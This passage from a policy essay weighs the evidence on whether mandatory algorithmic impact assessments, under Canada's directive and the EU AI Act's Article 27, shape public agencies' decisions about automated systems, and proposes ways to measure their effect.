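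The closest thing to an experiment is *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study in which 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing forms, including Canada's, for an imagined generative AI system. Some of them saw the risks differently afterwards, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence that the exercise can change people's minds. But the students did not have to work with a budget, a deadline or a minister waiting for a launch. Officials under those pressures may notice the same risks and still treat the form as a formality.

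European evidence suggests that many officials would struggle to do the assessment well. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI systems don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically (FRA, 2025). The agency interviewed people from all three groups, in fields that included public benefits (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). The finding is a reason for guidance and training, and perhaps for the postponement, though a delay helps only if agencies use the time to learn.

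The Canadian government has also had doubts about compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat could not be confident that departments were following the directive five years after it took effect.

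Counting the published assessments would not show whether they work. A Canadian department has to publish its final results before it launches a system, but if a team abandons a system because of its first assessment, nothing has to be published. The public collection therefore covers only systems that went ahead, and the most successful assessments could be missing from it. The same problem will affect the summaries in the EU database.

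### Whether the requirement is worth having

The best argument for compulsory assessments is that they give people outside the agency a record they can use. When DWP withheld most details of its advances model, claimants had little information with which to challenge it. A published assessment at least commits an agency to a stated purpose, which a journalist or a court can later compare with what the model predicts. In Canada, the form also names the senior official responsible for the programme, who therefore has a reason to ask questions before signing, particularly if the answers will be public.

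Requiring an assessment before a system can launch also helps, because it gives developers who have doubts a chance to raise them and busy managers a reason to listen.

A weakness of these assessments is that the agency that wants the system carries them out. It decides how serious the risks are and, outside Canada's higher impact levels, usually needs no one else's approval. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, accepts that impact assessments can structure accountability but notes that their effectiveness depends on an institution's incentives and how it conducts them. A department under pressure to clear a backlog has an incentive to rate the risks as moderate and the safeguards as adequate. Even if it consults people, officials' summaries can leave out their objections, as Pandey and Saxena argued about Allegheny's meetings.

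Timing may matter even more. Canada asks for the first assessment at the start of design, when changing the target is still easy. Article 27 requires one only before first use. By then, an agency may have signed a contract for a finished product, and it can realistically only add safeguards or abandon the product and lose the money. Safeguards such as an appeals process would not make a model that predicts cost predict need instead. An EU agency that wants its assessment to influence the choice of model should complete it before buying one and include the question about the target in its request for bids.

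Canada could also find out with little extra work whether its assessments have any effect, because departments already complete the form twice. If departments had to publish both versions, researchers could see which answers changed between design and launch, and investigate whether the system had changed or only its description. The Secretariat could also publish a yearly count of projects that departments abandoned after the first assessment, with their reasons.
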